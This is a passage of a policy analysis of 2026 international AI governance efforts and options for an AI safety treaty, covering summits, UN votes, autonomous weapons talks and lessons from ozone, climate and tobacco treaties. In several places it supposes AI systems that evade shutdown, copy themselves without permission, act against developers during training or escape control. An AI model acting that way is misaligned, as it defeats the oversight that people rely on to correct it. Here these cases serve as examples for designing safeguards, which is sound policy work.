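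In late September, US President Donald Trump responded with a milder measure, a voluntary accord that he signed with the heads of six technology companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could be useful, particularly if its reports were made public. But a company can leave a voluntary accord when compliance becomes expensive, and no other government is a party to this one.

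### The US and Chinese positions

The UN Security Council also discussed AI in September. According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), the US representative firmly rejected global governance of AI and any shifting of responsibility to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view would serve an attempt by some major powers to keep their technological superiority through monopoly. He probably meant the United States. Trump told the UN that his country was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

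CNews is a second-hand source on the meeting, but its account of the American position fits what Lovelace had said in February. The Chinese position is harder to assess, because a government risks little by calling for restrictions if it expects its main rival to refuse them. China voted to appoint the scientific panel and would vote for Russia's draft resolution in November, but neither vote committed a Chinese developer to anything. If China offered to accept a specific limit, with some way for others to check it, that would be much better evidence that it wants restrictions.

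The two governments did agree to talk. After a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

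The American government objects to giving the UN authority over AI, but it is willing to deal directly with its main competitor. Talks between these two countries may do more to reduce existential risk than a declaration by a hundred others. But the reported agreement does not limit what either country may build. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told CNA that he would call their relations a truce, and that the two countries would have to build trust slowly before they could deal with the hardest issues.

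### Singapore's proposal and the Finnish–Norwegian declaration

Balakrishnan told the General Assembly on 26 September that countries "must explore all options", including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. His wording was more cautious than the headlines, which reported that Singapore had proposed such a convention. Afterwards he told reporters that it was too early to conclude whether one was necessary.

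He was more definite that it was too late to halt AI development, because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the huge financial incentives for companies that already have frontier models. He proposed continuing to invest in AI while building safeguards alongside it, which he compared to a fast car's need for good brakes, seat belts and traffic lights that everyone understands in the same way.

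Balakrishnan's reasons are political and commercial, so they could change. Two weeks earlier, Amodei and Altman had asked for a slower pace even though their companies had the incentives he described. This is only limited evidence that the incentives aren't decisive, because a company risks much less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, and a coordinated slowdown is a smaller request than a halt. Still, a minister who starts from the view that a halt is impossible will probably not draft a treaty that allows for one. Without that provision, the treaty would offer no remedy if developers came close to building a system that nobody knew how to control.

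The safeguards he described were rigorous tests before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly. The limits would come closest to a prohibition, but the only one he suggested was that a human being should control the nuclear button. Tests before deployment would miss a system that acted against its developers during training, unless governments defined "deployment" to include use inside the company.

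Balakrishnan also suggested a new international institution similar to the ITU or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states use nuclear material peacefully. A body like the ITU could make tests comparable between countries, while one like the IAEA would have to check what governments and companies were doing, which would require far more trust or far more intrusive access. He acknowledged that countries lacked trust, and proposed starting with scientific cooperation because it can go ahead while governments disagree about rules. He also insisted that every state should have a meaningful role, not only those with the most advanced models or the most money.

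Other governments asked for more that week. Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdogan called for a common international legal framework for AI. According to The Straits Times, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international government oversight of frontier models instead of corporate self-regulation. Singapore joined the declaration.

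The declaration is the most demanding of the year's calls by governments, because it asks for legally binding oversight of frontier models. But it is soft law, so its signatories remain free to reject any treaty that would provide that oversight. The more useful test will be whether they propose a treaty text, and whether it would bind the states where companies develop frontier models.

### The Paris Call for AI Security

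On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. They included leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as well as the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). China is not on that list. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

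The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Security. The French presidency described it as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response to the risks of advanced models. It gives different jobs to different signatories:

- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating and managing risks. The evaluations will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control.
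- Signatories will publish evaluation results that are not sensitive, in standard formats and in one public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their systems, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, create ways to interrupt their operation, and strengthen internal oversight.
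- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

This addresses existential risk much more directly than the Council of Europe convention does. It explicitly mentions loss of control and calls for developers to be able to interrupt their systems. An independent evaluation could give a government early warning of a dangerous capability, and a whistleblower could reveal what a company had left out of its public report.

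But the reported commitments don't specify when a developer must stop. If an independent evaluator found that a new model could evade attempts to shut it down, the developer would be committed to disclosing the risk, and perhaps to reporting an incident, but would have no stated duty to delete the model or suspend training. The French presidency's communiqué also includes no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The mechanism for interrupting a model may be the most valuable item, but it would help only if it worked on a system that was trying to avoid being interrupted.

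It is also unclear how far the support extends. After the meeting, Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on the three priorities of evaluation, incident warnings and developers' responsibility (post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). Two weeks later he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but he is not a head of state or government, so his attendance does not show that the United States is one of the 18.

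Some participants had different plans for what should come next. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham intended to make AI a leading priority of the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but emphasised that states could take different approaches to supervising models. Her point is compatible with comparable testing but harder to reconcile with a treaty that requires every country to apply the same limit.

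Macron later suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering markets, dpa-AFX reported. A developer now loses little by refusing to sign, but under this rule it would lose customers, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lose trade in the chemicals the treaty controls. His idea remained a suggestion, and the governments that control the largest markets would have to turn it into law.

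### The Bridgetown summit and Guterres's deadline

The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. According to Mediafax, the organisers wanted to identify common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, not to adopt a treaty or binding rules. Guterres told the summit that there was no need to assume a single model for every country. He asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency.

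At the close, Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, but reports differ on how much he asked for. dpa-AFX reports that he called on member states to "begin discussions" on the framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop it within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place. Mediafax, relaying AFP, also gives the one-year deadline. The versions are compatible, since states must begin discussions before they can finish a framework. For drafting purposes, November 2027 is best treated as Guterres's target, not a date that governments accepted.

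The word "framework" can also mislead, because a risk management framework does not have to be a treaty. It is usually a set of methods for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, and it can be voluntary. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the future framework should help each country develop its own ways of evaluating and managing AI risks. That could describe either a handbook or a treaty. Guterres's request for independent oversight goes further, because overseers need access to what they oversee, but the reports do not specify who would be overseen or what the overseers could do about a failure.

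The deadline also has a practical weakness, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and almost all of the year falls under his successor. Guterres promised to recommend that the next Secretary-General pay special attention to the control of AI, but neither of them can order governments to negotiate.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that most AI systems run on, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep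 frontier models under human control.

The case for this investment is partly about safety. According to figures Gill presented, high-income countries have around 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, and low-income countries have six. A country without such a team may not recognise an AI-driven attack on its hospitals or power grid, or be able to warn its neighbours. More teams would help with misuse and with recovery from a lesser catastrophe. They would do much less to prevent the development of an uncontrollable system in a country that already has the experts and computers. Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lay with two countries and a limited number of companies.

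### The vote on Russia's draft resolution

On 24 November, one day after the summit, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. Agreement was difficult even though the text set no limits on AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with Brazil, China and India among the supporters, according to 72news.ru, which relays the Russian news agency TASS.

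EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, dates the vote to 25 November and gives 47 abstentions. Russian reports give 42. The UN figure is the better one to use, but the difference does not affect the result.

The draft's title refers to support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The draft presents the UN as a place for states to discuss how civilian AI can help development, and it calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the resolution opposes letting a small group of countries and corporations monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing nations, and excludes military applications.

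Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western countries opposed the draft to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology and assisting development. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive discussions. The United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus, and Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

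Chumakov could be partly right, because diplomats sometimes use procedural objections to avoid saying what they really oppose. But the European votes in February count against a simple version of his explanation, because America's European allies voted then to appoint the panel that the draft ostensibly supports. Norway also voted against the draft two months after leading the declaration for binding oversight of frontier models. These governments clearly accept some international work on AI, but they rejected this text. A broader objection to the UN's role is more plausible for the United States, which opposed the panel from the start.

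Some other states also qualified their votes. Mexico supported the draft but asked states to respect the mandates that the General Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. A count of 79 therefore does not mean that 79 governments share Russia's view of how the world should govern AI.

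The General Assembly's plenary was due to consider the draft in December. Approval would not create a treaty, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states. Nothing in the reported text would require a developer to stop, test or disclose a model. The draft also excludes military uses, which include some of the activities most relevant to catastrophic misuse.

### How the talks on autonomous weapons ended

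Governments have spent much longer discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with limited human intervention. They hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that has the same two-step form as a framework convention and regulates particular weapons through protocols. The talks are therefore a good comparison for the stage when a future AI convention would need its first strict protocol.

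Support for new rules looked strong before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 163 countries voted on 29 October for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

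The conference ended early on 21 November with less than that. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and the conference changed "negotiate" to "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a few states can weaken a text that most of the others support.

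The talks on autonomous weapons continue, and the experts are supposed to finish in 2028. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) also reports that countries agreed to work towards a possible accord through 2028, without committing themselves to a treaty. 72news.ru misleadingly described the outcome as a postponement of the discussion until 2028.

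The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Both reactions are reasonable. After more than ten years of discussion, states have agreed to produce an instrument of some kind. But Guterres had wanted them to conclude a binding one by the end of 2026, and campaigners point out that armed forces are already using the technology on battlefields. Even if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, states will have to adopt and ratify it, then wait for it to enter into force.

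## Choosing between a framework convention, a single treaty and a smaller group

The talks on autonomous weapons have taken more than ten years inside a treaty with the two-step form, so the form alone does not make governments move quickly. Governments that want to limit dangerous AI have five main options:

- A framework convention with protocols, as in the CIGI proposal.
- One detailed treaty. They settle definitions, limits, inspections and penalties in a single text.
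- Separate treaties on single issues. One might cover AI in nuclear command and another engineered pathogens, each with its own members.
- An agreement among a few states, such as those whose companies build frontier models.
- Existing law. They write no new treaty and rely on duties that already bind them.

Existing law would save years of negotiation, provided that it already required governments to restrain AI developers.

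### Whether existing law already obliges states to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, which says that when an activity could cause serious and irreversible harm, governments should not delay preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. They regard this as a general principle of international law, so it would bind even states that had never signed a treaty containing it. They combine it with the right to life. Human rights law forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats that others create. If both steps hold, governments have to regulate AI developers even though nobody can say how probable extinction is.

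Precaution suits extinction risk because a government that waited for proof might get it too late to act. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey proves little about the danger itself, but precaution requires only a credible possibility. Judges have also become more willing to derive duties to regulate from general rules. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must use due diligence, which can include regulating private companies, to prevent significant harm to the climate.

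The legal status of the precautionary principle is too unsettled to fully support the argument. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. A government that did not want to regulate AI could also cite two international bodies that stopped short of calling it binding general law. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide the question, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend in that direction.

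Even if a court accepted the whole argument, it would still have to decide what the duty required. Precaution does not settle whether a government should ban a kind of training, license it or merely ask for test results, and the United States could cite its voluntary accord of September 2026 as a preventive measure. A government could even invoke precaution against strict rules, on the ground that slower AI research would delay medical treatments. The duty therefore fails the first of the five conditions, since it does not specify a dangerous activity.

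It also binds the most important states unevenly. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main worldwide treaty that protects the right to life, while China has signed but not ratified it. Neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state would struggle to bring a case against either.

The argument is more useful to people who want a new agreement. A sceptical government may object that the danger is unproven. The precautionary principle is a recognised answer to that objection, and drafters could include it in a convention's principles. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that no legal framework for this threat exists, and they offer the duty as a basis for building one.

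### What a framework gains and loses

Villalobos and Maas compare a framework convention on AI mainly with the piecemeal approach of separate, more detailed treaties. They favour the framework but concede a good deal to its critics.

The main advantage of a framework convention is political. Rival governments can often accept a vague text when they cannot accept a precise one, and the convention then keeps them in the same institution. A Conference of the Parties guarantees every member a place in later negotiations and makes it harder for powerful states to choose new partners for each issue. That is valuable to a country such as Barbados or Singapore, but the United States might see it as a disadvantage, since it can already choose its partners.

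A framework convention also lets states learn before they commit to details. Villalobos and Maas refer to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but nobody yet knows what it will do, and by the time people know, it is hard to change. The two-step form allows governments to set up institutions early and write the rules later. A detailed treaty rushed out under pressure could fix poor rules in place for decades, because multilateral treaties are very hard to amend. A treaty drafted in early 2023, when chatbots dominated public discussion, would probably have contained little about AI agents that attack real systems during tests.

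The drawbacks mostly come from the same vagueness. A general duty sets a minimum that ambitious governments can exceed, but other governments treat it as all they need to do. If states accept different protocols with different reservations, they also recreate the fragmentation that a single framework was supposed to prevent. Matz-Lück adds that governments usually choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and that they will still be deadlocked when they start on the first strict protocol.

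For existential risk, the worst drawback of a framework convention may be false reassurance. Villalobos and Maas warn that a weak framework could create an "illusion of comprehensive international regulation" and displace better solutions. They also doubt that it is safe to begin with unspecific duties, because the dangers of AI could be more immediate than those of climate change or harder to repair.

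Treaties on weapons of mass destruction usually have stronger provisions than framework conventions. The text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, itself obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. A single detailed treaty on AI could likewise require safeguards on data centres or training runs. But its negotiators would have to resolve every hard question before anything took effect, so one dispute over inspections could delay limits that everyone accepted.

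Separate treaties avoid this problem, since states could agree on human control of nuclear weapons without waiting for agreement on anything else. They work less well when the danger comes from a general-purpose AI model. The same model might help one user design a pathogen and another attack a power grid, and its developer would be subject to two treaties with different members, definitions and inspectors. Both treaties might fail to cover a system that escaped its developer's control.

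Smaller groups can move faster, but Villalobos and Maas worry that they could produce rival treaties. In their scenario, the United States and its allies conclude a treaty on model safety, with duties light enough to preserve their technological lead. Countries that feel excluded might respond with their own treaty, perhaps under Chinese leadership, that combines strict rules on risk with strong duties to share benefits. The two sets of rules could then conflict. Countries split roughly this way in the November vote on Russia's draft resolution, with Brazil, China and India on one side and most Western governments on the other.

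States left out of the drafting may also refuse to join later. India has not joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, and Brazil did not join until 2022, partly because neither took part in the negotiations.

These objections to a group of allies are much weaker against a group that includes both the United States and China, because neither rival would need to build a competing regime. The two governments have already agreed to talk directly, and an agreement between them would bind most of the developers that matter now. But it would give everyone else no say over a danger they share, and it would not bind a capable developer that appeared in a third country.

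### Ozone, climate and tobacco

The ozone treaties are the best example of the two-step form working. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and foams, over about 12 years. Its members later phased out the listed chemicals almost completely, and the ozone layer is on course to recover by about 2066.

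Formal talks on the protocol lasted only nine months, helped by the growing scientific consensus. Governments were also frightened by the recent discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and they had little to lose because the chemical industry could soon supply cheap substitutes for CFCs.

The UN climate convention of 1992 had the same form and a much worse result. It contained no binding emissions cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added them, but only for industrialised countries. It could take effect only once industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 had joined. The United States declined to ratify, which left the protocol dependent on Russia, and it entered into force only in 2005. The emissions threshold was meant to guarantee that the important states took part, but it gave Russia the power to hold up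 the protocol for all the others.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each party to set itself a target and take measures towards it, but imposes no legal duty to reach it. Nearly every country joined, and the agreement took effect within a year. The United States' withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 75 percent between 1990 and 2024. Forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen from between four and seven degrees to about three, and the treaties may have contributed to this, along with cheaper renewable energy.

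The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, combines the loose commitments of a framework with specific obligations. It lists taxes only among the measures that a government's policy "may include", but it sets deadlines for other measures. Parties have three years to require health warnings that cover at least 30 percent of a cigarette pack, and five years to ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow.

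Statistical studies associate the WHO tobacco convention and its negotiation with faster adoption of stronger tobacco laws in some countries. The convention also helped Uruguay defend its tobacco controls before a tribunal, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. States adopted the convention's first protocol, on illicit trade, in 2012, but it did not take effect until 2018, 13 years after the convention did.

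| Subject | Formal talks began | Framework convention | First specific binding limits | Time from first talks to limits in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | January 1982 | Concluded 1985, in force 1988 | Montreal Protocol, in force January 1989 | 7 years |
| Climate | February 1991 | Concluded 1992, in force 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, in force February 2005 | 14 years |
| Tobacco | October 2000 | Concluded 2003, in force 2005 | The convention itself, in force February 2005 | Just over 4 years |

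Tobacco looks fastest because its specific duties were in the first treaty rather than a later one. Its advantage shrinks if the count ends when governments first had to comply. The Montreal Protocol's first limit applied from July 1989, the Kyoto Protocol's targets covered 2008 to 2012, and the first deadline for cigarette warnings fell in 2008. By that measure, tobacco and ozone each took about seven years and climate took 17.

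If formal talks on AI opened in January 2027, limits would take effect in 2031 on the tobacco schedule, in 2034 on the ozone schedule and in 2041 on the climate schedule. Even 2031 could be too late if the shorter forecasts of AI progress are right. The ozone schedule is also unusually short. Villalobos and Maas note that the two protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect ten and 21 years after the convention did.

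### How Montreal tightens its limits without fresh ratification

Under ordinary treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and most of them will have to go through national ratification again. The Montreal Protocol avoids this for one kind of change, called an adjustment. The procedure works as follows:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years.
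2. Any party can propose a faster phase-out of a chemical that the protocol already controls. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries that vote.
4. The new schedule takes effect six months after formal notice, and it binds every party, including those that voted against it.

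When states first ratify the protocol, they consent to later adjustments, but only to the limits on chemicals already listed. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which states must ratify. The parties have used adjustments at least six times and amendments five times.

In 2007 the Federated States of Micronesia and several larger allies campaigned for a faster phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which industry had adopted in place of CFCs. The Montreal Protocol already listed these chemicals, so the parties could speed up the phase-out by adjustment, and they agreed to do so within six months of the campaign's start.

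In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed limits on hydrofluorocarbons, another group of replacement chemicals, which do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. This needed an amendment, which the parties adopted in Kigali in 2016. The United States ratified it in 2022, and 172 countries had ratified it by January 2026. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because bringing new chemicals under an ozone treaty was bound to be more controversial than speeding up an existing timetable. Still, many parties needed several more years to ratify the amendment after agreeing on it.

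An AI agreement would need a similar adjustment procedure because its technical details would go out of date much faster than a list of chemicals. The treaty could then include the compute thresholds and lists of dangerous capabilities that the Council of Europe convention leaves out. The main text could fix the forbidden category and the duty to test, while the thresholds, required tests and deadlines would go in an annex that the parties could change by vote.

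The Montreal version would need some changes. An expert assessment every four years is too slow when capabilities change within months, so the parties to an AI agreement might need one every six months and an emergency procedure in between. The voting rule is harder to design. States with frontier developers are unlikely to accept limits that other states could tighten against their wishes, but if each of them had a veto, one government could block every change, as happens in the talks on autonomous weapons. A possible compromise is to require a larger majority for loosening a limit than for tightening it. Each party would also need a national law that let its regulator apply a new limit immediately. Without one, the limit would avoid the wait for ratification but still have to wait for domestic legislation.

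### Where AI resembles ozone and where it does not

Frontier AI most resembles CFCs on the supply side. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and a few build frontier models, so in both cases governments can identify the companies they need to regulate. The harm also crosses borders. No country could protect its part of the ozone layer while others kept producing CFCs, and no country could be sure it was safe from an uncontrolled AI system if it regulated only its own developers.

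AI has no equivalent of the cheap substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator that used a different gas kept food just as cold, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international controls when it could expect to sell the replacements. Narrower AI systems could replace general-purpose models for some tasks, such as predicting protein structures. But a company that wants to automate most office work, or an army that wants better cyberweapons, has no safer product that would do the same job. Amodei's and Altman's calls for a slower pace are therefore not quite comparable to DuPont's change of position, because restraint would cost their companies much more.

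Countries also had little strategic reason to cheat on CFCs, because secret production gained them little more than cheap refrigerant. Secretly training a more capable AI system might give a country a military advantage over its rivals, so countries would be more tempted to break an AI agreement and more afraid that others were breaking it. The Montreal Protocol did use trade restrictions and a fund for poorer countries to make membership attractive, but its members had far less to gain by cheating.

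Governments would also find it harder to tell whether an AI agreement was working. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists could measure the ozone layer every year and show whether the treaty was effective. A long period without an AI catastrophe might mean that an agreement was effective, that the danger was never as great as people feared, or that developers had not yet reached the dangerous capabilities. The parties to Montreal could also begin with a 50 percent cut and improve on it later, which would be much riskier in an agreement to prevent an existential catastrophe.

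The Montreal Protocol is a good model for the procedures of an AI treaty, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon governments will agree to one, because the features that AI lacks are largely the ones that made governments willing to sign the protocol.

### What research on other treaties suggests

Three conventions are a small sample, and one biased toward success, because failed negotiations leave no convention to study. Governments tried to agree on a forest convention before the 1992 Rio summit, for example, but gave up. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) is a much broader review.

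The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects quantitatively, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for a combined analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

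The studies measured very different outcomes, including trade and torture. To compare them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of countries, so the team is less likely to have chosen those comparisons because the results were striking.

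Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few were associated with harm. Child labour, for instance, increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

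Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, which the team defined as specific consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for an AI agreement that, like the Paris Call, would rely on published evaluations and incident reports.

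But the finding rests on very few treaties. Two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security matters did, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. With only two cases outside trade and finance, nobody can reliably separate the effect of sanctions from everything else unusual about those treaties. For example, states that accept sanctions may have been more committed from the start. The trade treaties cannot settle the question, because they worked with or without enforcement, as Poirier told Nautilus.

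Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also did better, particularly groups of fewer than about five countries, and treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken a text step by step until everyone can accept it. The talks on autonomous weapons fit that explanation. Small groups may also do better because their members already agree or because they choose easier problems, in which case shrinking the group would not make a hard problem easier.

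The team found that studies showed the largest effects around signature, much smaller ones after ratification and none after entry into force, Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. He concludes that treaties work mainly through the attention and social pressure that negotiations create. If so, talks on an AI convention could influence governments years before it became binding. However, governments may tend to sign treaties when they are already changing their policies, which would produce the same pattern even if the treaties had no effect.

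The review has some limits that matter especially for AI. It covers only 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers cannot assign countries to treaties at random. An average that shows no clear effect may hide a few successes, and the Montreal Protocol shows that environmental treaties can work. A z-statistic also depends partly on how much data a study had, so it is a poor measure of how much a treaty changed in practice. Above all, no such method can measure a treaty's effect on a catastrophe that has never happened. The review gives some reason to include sanctions and to start with a small group. It does not support Poirier and Hoffman's broader recommendation that non-trade treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, at least while the evidence on enforcement comes from two treaties.

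### A hybrid convention

Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention that would cover most international questions about AI, including safety standards, joint research, emergencies and the sharing of benefits. Where states already agree, it would set specific duties from the start and provide means to implement them, which framework conventions usually lack. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, an earlier example, set detailed rules on transport in the main treaty and left liability for later.

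They also propose several provisions to prevent delay. The convention could list the protocols that its members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. An existing or new institution should be able to verify compliance immediately. If that is politically impossible, the convention should create a basic verification system that the Conference of the Parties can develop without a protocol. Access to other members' markets or to some benefits of AI could depend on compliance. The deadlines would probably help least, because members could negotiate as required and still fail to agree.

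The design depends on how much states already agree on, and here Villalobos and Maas are too optimistic. They cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and a growing view among governments and experts that some types or uses of AI should be forbidden. They suggest that a convention could therefore prohibit highly advanced systems that plan over long periods, may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or are very easy to misuse. But a government can support safe AI without committing to any particular ban, and Russia's draft resolution divided governments even though it set no limits. Governments seem closer to agreement on comparable tests, incident warnings and human control of nuclear weapons. A hybrid limited to those subjects would be worth having, but it would not ban training an uncontrollable system.

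Limits on training would then have to come from the few states that can impose them, while the wider convention went ahead with the rest. Making these limits a protocol open only to the convention's members would be a mistake, because the United States rejects UN authority over AI and might refuse the convention while accepting a limit that also bound China. Villalobos and Maas mention in a note that some framework conventions have implementing agreements open to states outside the parent treaty. A safety agreement of that kind could start with two or three governments, admit others later and include its own adjustment procedure.

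Poorer countries could fairly object that a separate safety agreement would take away some of their leverage. In a single package, they could make their support for safety rules conditional on access to AI and a share of its benefits. The states that negotiated the separate agreement would have to offer them something in return, especially if they later wanted those countries to refuse to host developers trying to escape its limits.

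## Defining what is forbidden, licensed or reported

A safety agreement among two or three governments would still have to tell an official what to refuse. Suppose a company plans to train a new general-purpose model and asks its regulator for permission to begin. The answer depends on what the agreement restricts, and drafters have five main choices:

- Training computation. The agreement sets a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a chip. A regulator can apply the rule before training starts, because the company has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long. The rule misses dangerous models that need little computation and catches harmless ones that need a lot.
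- Measured capability. The agreement restricts models that can do certain dangerous things, such as help a beginner make a pathogen. It catches a dangerous model however the company built it. But testers can measure a capability only once the model has it, and they may overlook it.
- Behaviour. The agreement forbids systems that copy themselves without permission, for example, or resist attempts to shut them down. This comes closest to describing loss of control, but a regulator may learn of the behaviour only when it happens, which could be too late.
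- Research. The agreement forbids work on certain methods, such as those that make training cheaper. It can slow progress that needs few chips. It may also stop useful science, and a small team could hide its work.
- Use. The agreement forbids certain applications, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. People can easily understand the rule, and it leaves other uses alone. It does nothing about a system that escapes its developer before anyone has put it to use.

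Only the limits on computation and research can keep developers from building a dangerous model. They are also the least precise, so most detailed proposals combine several kinds of limit. The proposals differ mainly in whether a developer may continue until someone finds a danger or must wait until someone shows the system is safe.

### Four tiers and five bodies

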